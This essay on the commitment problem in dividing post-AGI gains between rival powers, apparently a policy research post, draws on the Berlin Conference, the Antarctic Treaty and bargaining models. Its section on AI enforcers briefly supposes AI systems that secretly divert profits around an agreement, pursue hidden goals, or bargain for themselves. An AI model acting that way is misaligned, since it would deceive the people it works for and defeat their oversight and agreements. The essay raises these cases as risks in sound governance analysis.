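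But it is hard to tell how much difference the rule made. It covered only the coasts, and Lumen Learning's *The General Act of the Conference* notes that European powers later claimed a good deal of land in the interior without showing that they occupied it. Swanepoel (2025) notes that many boundaries already existed when the conference opened, and even the German Foreign Office says the conference sped up a scramble that had already begun. Craven's *Between law and history* says that legal scholars often treat the conference as a turning point, while historians have often doubted its importance.

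A dispute in the following years shows why the powers might have cared about establishing a presence first, with or without the rule. Portugal had long claimed parts of eastern Central Africa because its explorers had reached them earlier, but British citizens had since set up missions there. An 1891 treaty ended the dispute and fixed the borders of a British protectorate in what is now Malawi. Presence on the ground seems to have counted for more than an old claim, though Britain was also much more powerful than Portugal.

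In 1891 and 1892, the British South Africa Company raced the Congo Free State, the private colony of King Leopold II of Belgium, to claim Katanga. Leopold's expedition won, and its members killed the local ruler, Msiri. Katanga is far from the coast, so Articles 34 and 35 did not apply to it. It was also rich in minerals, which would have attracted both sides under almost any rule.

The scramble is therefore weak evidence that a bad rule causes a build-up, and better evidence that a rule covering only part of what the powers want leaves them free to compete for the rest.

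### Choosing a date that has already passed

A rule can reward possession without starting a scramble if it counts only what each side had on a past date. Suppose a fisheries agency plans to give each boat a quota based on its catch. If the agency counts next year's catch, every owner has a reason to catch as many fish as possible that year. Extra fishing earns no quota if the agency counts only fish caught before anyone had heard of the plan.

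The parties to an AI settlement could do the same with chips, factories or territory, for example by basing their shares on what each had on January 1, 2026. A data center that opened later could still earn money for its owner, but it would not increase the owner's share of the future. The date would have to fall before the parties began to expect such a rule, because otherwise they could have prepared for it.

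The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 contains a clause of roughly this kind. Under Article IV, nothing a country does while the treaty is in force can support a claim to territory, and no country can make a new claim or enlarge an old one. A country that builds a research station therefore gains no legal right to the land around it. But Article IV freezes the older claims without resolving them or dividing the territory. It also applies only while the treaty lasts, so a country that expected the treaty to end might still want a station there. It's hard to know how much the clause has discouraged building, since Antarctica is remote, extremely cold and expensive to occupy anyway.

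Basing shares on a past date works only if the parties believe that nobody will change it. Suppose two equal rivals have agreed on fixed shares but think there is a 30 percent chance that everything will be divided by current strength instead. In the simple model, this has the same effect as a strength weight of 0.3, so each builds 7.5 units for a prize of 100. That is much less than the 25 each would build if current strength were certain to decide the shares, but the more they build, the more tempted one of them may be to reopen the agreement.

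States would also disagree about the date. At the Berlin Conference, Germany, a newcomer to Africa, wanted strict conditions for any legal right to territory, which would have weakened older claims. China might similarly prefer a date before the American chip controls of October 2022, and the United States a date after the controls had increased its lead. If their present strength decided the date, part of the incentive to build up strength, which a past date was supposed to remove, would return.

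Measuring past strength is difficult too. Inspectors can count the chips in a data center today, but to estimate how many it held in the past, they would have to rely on sales records, tax returns and satellite images. A side might exaggerate what it used to have, just as it might hide what it has now.

### Choosing shares that nobody can increase

The parties could avoid measuring strength by writing fixed percentages into the agreement, and these need not be equal. A 90–10 split would discourage a later build-up just as well as a 50–50 split, so long as nobody could reopen the agreement. A side that was far ahead might accept the 90–10 split.

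But the usual race before signing would remain unless the parties based the percentages on a past date or on something that has little to do with strength.

One such rule would divide shares by population, which a government can't quickly increase. But China has about four times as many people as the United States, so the American government would almost certainly reject a division by population alone. The rule would also have to count only humans. If copies of an AI system counted as people, a side with enough chips could create millions of new claimants in a day, and compute would again determine the shares.

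Giving each party an equal share could create a similar problem. If a party could double its share by splitting in two, alliances would formally break up and powerful countries would sponsor new states. The agreement would need to name the parties in advance and let each divide its own share as it liked.

If something can't be divided, such as control of a single shared system, the parties could allocate it by lottery, with odds that are equal or follow the fixed percentages. A binding lottery would remove the incentive to build up strength to influence who gets it, but risk-averse governments would probably prefer an arrangement that guaranteed them something.

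### Covering what isn't valuable yet

The parties also need to decide what the shares apply to. An agreement that covered chips and territory on Earth but left out space would resemble the rule for African coasts. Each side would have less reason to compete over data centers and more reason to prepare to reach the asteroids first.

In the simple model, the competition that remains after a partial agreement could be large. Suppose an agreement fixes the division of assets worth 80 and leaves other assets worth 20 to be divided by strength. Two equal sides would each build 5. If the uncovered assets later turned out to be worth 200, each side would build 50, twice as much as if strength had decided the division of the original 100.

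This is a good reason to include resources that seem almost worthless today. They are also easier to divide while neither side depends on them or has spent much money to reach them. The parties can't list every resource that might become valuable, but they could agree to split anything not on the list in the same fixed proportions. Neither side would then have a reason to race to own a newly discovered resource, though they might still need to reward whoever found it.

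## Whether a commitment made now would hold once one side is ahead

Fixed shares are vulnerable to the commitment problem because they discourage a build-up only if both sides expect to keep to them later, when one side may be strong enough to take more.

Fearon explained how a rising state and a declining one can end up at war. The rising state would like to promise not to exploit its future strength, to persuade its rival not to attack. But once it is stronger, it will have an incentive to demand more. The declining state may therefore fight early, even if it never expects an invasion, because it fears "the peace it will have to accept" later. This can happen even if both sides understand each other's intentions perfectly.

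Suppose two equally strong sides are dividing a future worth 100, and a war would destroy 20 of it. Each has an even chance of winning the remaining 80, so fighting now is worth 40 to each. But side 1 will soon have an 80% chance of winning. Fighting will then be worth 64 to side 1, which will accept nothing less, so side 2 can expect at most 36 if it waits and does better by attacking now. Both would prefer a lasting 50–50 split to war now, but side 2 can't rely on side 1 to settle for 50 once it could fight for 64.

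Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, showed that if the sides are patient, such bargains fail when power shifts between one round of bargaining and the next by more than the value that peace preserves. In the example, side 1's payoff from fighting rises by 24, which is more than the 20 a war would destroy. If side 1's odds of winning rose only to 70 percent, its payoff would rise by 16 and side 2 would wait. A slow shift is less dangerous than a sudden one because the sides can adjust the terms in small steps.

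AI could shift the balance of power very suddenly. The essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* puts the chance that a country developing superintelligence alone would gain a decisive strategic advantage at more than 50 percent. If it did, other countries could no longer punish it for breaking its earlier treaties. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* raises the same problem for bargains between people and AI systems, because the systems' abilities might jump unexpectedly or grow faster as they improve themselves.

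Fearon's historical examples show that a promise can be worth little in such a situation. In 1914, Russia might have calmed Germany and Austria by promising restraint in the Balkans, but the deal was "so obviously unenforceable as to not be worth proposing". In 1939, Finland refused to give Stalin a few tiny islands, largely because it expected him to use them to press for more, and the Winter War followed.

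### What a doubtful promise is worth

A promise can reduce the build-up even if nobody fully believes it. In the simple model, a 30 percent chance that strength would decide everything had the same effect as a strength weight of 0.3. Likewise, if both sides think a promise of equal shares will hold with probability *q*, the strength weight is 1 − *q*. With a prize of 100, a promise that both sides give a 50 percent chance of holding reduces each side's build-up from 25 units to 12.5. Each further ten percentage points of belief reduce it by another 2.5 units. This is an extension of the simple model, not a published result.

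The calculation holds *q* fixed, but a promise is probably less likely to survive a large lead. Suppose *q* is 0.8 while the sides are level, so each builds 5 units and keeps 45. Side 1 could instead build 20 units and become four times as strong as its rival. If *q* stayed at 0.8, side 1 would keep only 36. But if the promise was certain to fail at that point, side 1 would get 80 and keep 60. Side 1 does better by building 20 units than 5 whenever the promise has less than an even chance of surviving the lead.

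Small leads are less of a problem, because a side with 52 percent of the strength gains little by breaking an agreement that already gives it 50 percent. A commitment made now therefore needs a way to prevent a large lead, or a way to keep the agreed shares in place if one develops.

### Growing in step

Forethought suggests that two great powers could agree to grow in proportion, with each retaliating if the other grew too fast. This would work only if each side could see what the other had, no single violation could be decisive, and both cared enough about the future to want the arrangement to continue. Cold War arms control relied on similar conditions. Satellites and inspectors checked compliance, and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited defenses so that both sides stayed vulnerable. The United States left that treaty in 2002, a decade after the Soviet Union collapsed.

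Missiles are easier to count than AI capabilities are to measure. Satellites can help estimate how many chips a data center holds, but they can't show what algorithms it runs. If industry or computing power could double every five weeks, a violation that went unnoticed for ten weeks would give the cheater a fourfold lead over a rival that had stood still. With a doubling time of one year, the same delay would give a lead of about 14 percent.

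Retaliation is also useless against a side that has already won. Fearon compares this to two gunslingers who each prefer peace to a gunfight, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Expecting to meet again for years doesn't help them cooperate, because a dead gunslinger can't retaliate.

A smaller advantage from striking first can undo an equal split. Suppose two sides are equally strong, a war would destroy 20 of the 100 at stake, and whoever attacks first wins 70 percent of the time. An attacker can then expect 56, so each side does better by attacking unless the settlement gives it at least that much, and 100 isn't enough to give both sides 56. By Powell's formula, no division is stable here once attacking first gives a side more than a 62.5 percent chance of winning.

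The leader could also limit its own growth or give away some of its strength. Fearon points out that a rising state can benefit from doing so if that prevents a war. For this reason, European powers that gained territory sometimes let their rivals make compensating gains. Goldstein similarly proposes capping improvements in AI capabilities to make war between AI systems and people less likely.

Such transfers work best when they can be made in small pieces. Powell shows that a side may prefer war to giving up something that would shift the balance abruptly, such as an important mountain pass. The weights of a leading AI model, the numbers that determine how it behaves, might be like that, because a rival that received a full copy would get most of the model's abilities at once. A leader could share chips or electricity more gradually.

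### Renewing the agreement in stages

With a short agreement, neither side has to trust the other for long. Power has less time to shift between renewals, so the sides can adjust the terms before either prefers war. But if the new terms depend on the sides' relative strength, short agreements also lead the sides to race before each renewal, as Forethought warned.

Suppose two sides agree to an equal split for 20 years and expect their strength to decide a permanent division after that. If the permanent prize is worth 100 at that point, each side will build 25 units of strength before the 20 years end. Valued today, the cost of building them is about 3 for a side that discounts the future by 10 percent a year, but still about 20 for a side that discounts it by 1 percent.

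The Antarctic Treaty is an encouraging precedent for a different kind of staged agreement. Before it, according to *Averting the Battle for Antarctica*, countries tore down each other's flags, destroyed each other's scientific stations and sent rival expeditions to the same places. *The Antarctic Treaty* (1959) took effect in June 1961. Its 30-year review happens only if a member entitled to take part in the regular consultative meetings asks for it, according to the text in the Gesetzblatt der DDR (1975), East Germany's law gazette.

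Unlike an expiry date, a review leaves the existing terms in force while the parties negotiate. A strong country then has less bargaining power, because its rivals can refuse a worse deal and keep the old one. People often mistake a review for an expiry date. ASOC's *The Antarctic Treaty* (2024), from a coalition of environmental groups, corrects the common belief that the treaty will expire in 2048. In that year, a review clause opens in a separate environmental protocol, which has banned mining since 1998.

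Countries show some signs of maneuvering before 2048. Daily Maverick (2025), a South African news outlet, reports that American negotiators insisted on a way to withdraw starting in 2048, to protect future US rights to resources. Daily Maverick (2024) reports that Russia has carried out seismic surveys since the mining ban began. The surveys might be preparation for a renegotiation, but they also have scientific uses, so they are weak evidence of a race.

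Antarctica's rules also limit what a country can gain by building more stations. The United States, Russia and China have equal voting power, as *Antarctica Strategic Competitions Next Frozen Frontier* notes, so extra stations don't bring extra votes. NTI's *Antarctic Treaty* adds that members can inspect any station at any time, although no administrative body oversees the treaty. An AI settlement could copy the equal votes, the inspections and the rule that old terms continue. But these would not stop a country strong enough to leave and take what it wanted.

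### AI systems that bind their owners

Forethought suggests that each side could put AI systems in charge of punishing violations, even when punishment would no longer do any good. It compares this to "Dead Hand", a Cold War mechanism for automatic nuclear retaliation, but expects that AI could answer a small violation with a small response. The AI systems could also damage their own side if it broke the agreement.

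*Treaty-Following AI*, from the Institute for Law & AI, proposes AI agents that would obey their government unless an order would breach a particular treaty. If such agents ran most of a country's army and industry, its leaders would find it very hard to break the treaty. This could make a leading country's promises to share the benefits of AI more believable to weaker countries, which would otherwise expect it to break those promises as its lead grew. It might also reduce the need for intrusive inspections, which governments dislike because they can expose military secrets.

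Companies would face a similar problem, as Cullen O'Keefe shows in *Law-Following AI 3*. Suppose two AI companies agree to split their profits so that neither has to race, and one then builds an AI to maximize the value of its shares. The AI could secretly earn money and mail checks straight to the shareholders, keeping the profits out of the company's accounts. O'Keefe proposes that both companies use only AI agents that obey the law and treat the agreement as binding on them. A neutral inspector would check the agents, and neither company could use AI in a legal dispute unless the other had equal access to it.

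All of these proposals require each side to know that the AI it inspected is the one its rival is using. The rival must also be unable to replace that AI with a more obedient model, and replacing it might become easier as the rival's lead in AI grows. Hackers could also take over the AIs, and an AI secretly pursuing its own goals would keep to the treaty only while doing so served those goals.

### Building an enforcer or merging

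Two rivals could instead enforce the agreement by building a force stronger than either of them. Forethought imagines an impartial military run by AI systems that the United States and China had designed together, much like Consensus-1 in *AI 2027*. A world police force of this kind has never been feasible, partly because everyone would compete to control it. Forethought hopes that both sides could verify the AI systems' motives and protect those motives from tampering.

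Handing forces over to the enforcer would be the hardest part. If force simply adds up, two equal powers would each have to give the enforcer more than a third of their forces to make it stronger than either of them. If one power had 80 percent of the total, each would have to give up more than 44 percent. The stronger power would have to do this while it could still take most of what it wanted by force, so it would be less likely to agree the longer the two waited.

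The countries could also merge some government functions so that neither could manage without the other. Members of the European Union did this with trade policy, competition rules and, in many cases, their currency, partly to make war between them unthinkable. Forethought mentions Goldstein and Salib's proposal that rival powers develop frontier AI together.

Mutual dependence can hold countries to a commitment only while they still need each other. Europe's integration took decades, but a country with advanced AI and robots might quickly learn to replace whatever its partner had supplied. Joint AI development would avoid this only if neither country could copy the system and improve it in secret.

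### An enforcer without agreed terms

*Freeing Thucydides*, a 2026 essay that credits its central idea to the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, makes a fairly optimistic case that AI could enforce agreements between rival powers if it could reliably follow a set of rules forever. The essay argues that states can't agree to disarm because nobody can make them keep their promises. Within a country, the government enforces contracts, and the American states created an enforcer for themselves when they formed a federal government.

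The rivals could train the enforcer together or keep its weights in joint custody. The essay accepts that inspecting the weights wouldn't fully reveal how the AI would behave, and that one side might sabotage the training. But the parties could accept that uncertainty if the deal was better than the alternatives. Leaders might trust the AI systems proposing the deal because those systems would already be running their armies and economies. That would be a poor reason for trust if the systems, like DeepCent-2, were bargaining for themselves.

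Even with a perfect enforcer, each side would still have a reason to build up its strength before negotiating. The essay concludes that the "distribution of hard power at the time of negotiation" would decide the future. An enforcer could even make the race worse, because each side has more to gain from a settlement that is permanent than from a temporary one.

The enforcer would discourage a build-up only if the sides had already agreed on fixed shares and kept to that agreement until the enforcer was ready. Suppose the agreement has a 60 percent chance of lasting that long, and the enforcer then has a 90 percent chance of working. The agreement has a 54 percent chance of holding overall, so each side builds 11.5 units for a prize of 100. A perfect enforcer would reduce this only to 10 units. If the enforcer's chance of working stayed at 90 percent but the agreement also had a 90 percent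 chance of lasting until the enforcer was ready, each side would build less than 5.

A reader of the essay objected that rising stakes could make the fear of losing intolerable, so that "the situation ends in fire" before anyone builds an enforcer. The essay acknowledges that faster change makes commitments harder, but says higher stakes should also push the sides toward negotiation. Which effect is stronger depends partly on the cost of a war relative to the prize. If a war costs 20 and the prize is 100, Powell's condition predicts war only when the odds are about to shift by more than 25 percentage points. If the prize grows to 1,000 and the cost stays at 20, a shift of just over two points is enough.

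This supports the reader's worry, but the losses from war might also grow. A nuclear war that destroyed the factories and launch sites needed to get to space would put much of the larger prize out of reach. Still, according to the essay, building and testing an enforcer could take long enough for one side to gain a decisive advantage first.

### Who could make a commitment today

Nobody today can commit either the United States or China for the length of a post-AGI settlement.

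| Who commits | What they can bind | How long it might last |
|---|---|---|
| A US president | Federal agencies and diplomacy | Until this or a later president changes course |
| The US Congress | Spending and domestic law, and treaties with the Senate's consent | Until a later Congress changes the law or a president leaves the treaty |
| China's leadership | The state, the army and, largely, Chinese companies | As long as the leadership wants |
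| A company's board | The company's assets and contracts | Until the contract ends or a government overrides it |
| A developer writing a model's principles | The model's behavior, as far as training works | Until the developer changes the principles or replaces the model |

A law is harder to undo than a president's promise, but one Congress cannot bind the next, which Powell gives as an example of a commitment problem. In China, fewer people could stop the leadership from either keeping a promise or breaking it. International assurances can fail too. O'Keefe points out that Ukraine gave up the nuclear weapons it had inherited from the Soviet Union in return for security assurances that Russia later violated.

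Companies can go to court over a broken commitment, which states mostly can't do against each other. But a contract to share the wealth from AGI might be hard to enforce. Forethought notes that most common-law courts generally won't let people sign away income from a contract that doesn't exist yet. A government could also take over a company's computing power, as the American president partly does in *AI 2027*.

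A developer's published principles might matter more as AI systems do more of a country's work. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* suggests that a superintelligence could be unwilling to help its own country disempower others. A developer could write a rule against giving such help into its models' principles today, and outsiders could test whether the models followed it. But the developer could later revise the rule, and its government could demand a different version for military use.

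### Steps that could make a promise more believable

A public pledge of equal shares would be easy to make, and Fearon explains that a rival learns nothing from an announcement that a state would make whatever its real intentions were. The pledge would be more informative if breaking it would bring down the government or drive away the country's allies. Even those penalties might not deter a country that was about to gain control of nearly everything.

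The two governments could begin with a framework convention, a treaty that sets general obligations and leaves the details to later agreements. Villalobos and Maas (2024) examine this model for AI in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*. A framework convention would be easier to sign than a complete settlement, but it would discourage a build-up only if it fixed each side's share. A treaty also doesn't guarantee enforcement. Computer Weekly's *UK and others sign first ‘binding’ treaty on AI and human rights* reported that critics thought the Council of Europe's AI treaty had no real means of enforcement.

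Verification research could help almost any of the proposed remedies. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, acknowledges that inspectors would struggle to tell harmless AI work from dangerous work. Researchers could work on that problem now, and on ways to confirm which model a data center is running without revealing its secrets. Washington and Beijing could agree to test these methods through the AI dialogue they set up in 2026. Better verification could also frighten a government by showing that its rival was further ahead than it had thought, so the two governments would be wise to agree on limits before they share the results.

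The leader could also deliver part of the promised benefits early. Suppose it has promised its rival 30 units out of a future worth 100. If it supplies 10 of them now, as power plants and data centers on the rival's own territory, only the other 20 depend on the leader keeping its promise. The transfer would narrow the gap between the two. That would make the rest of the promise more believable, but harder for the leader's government to defend at home.
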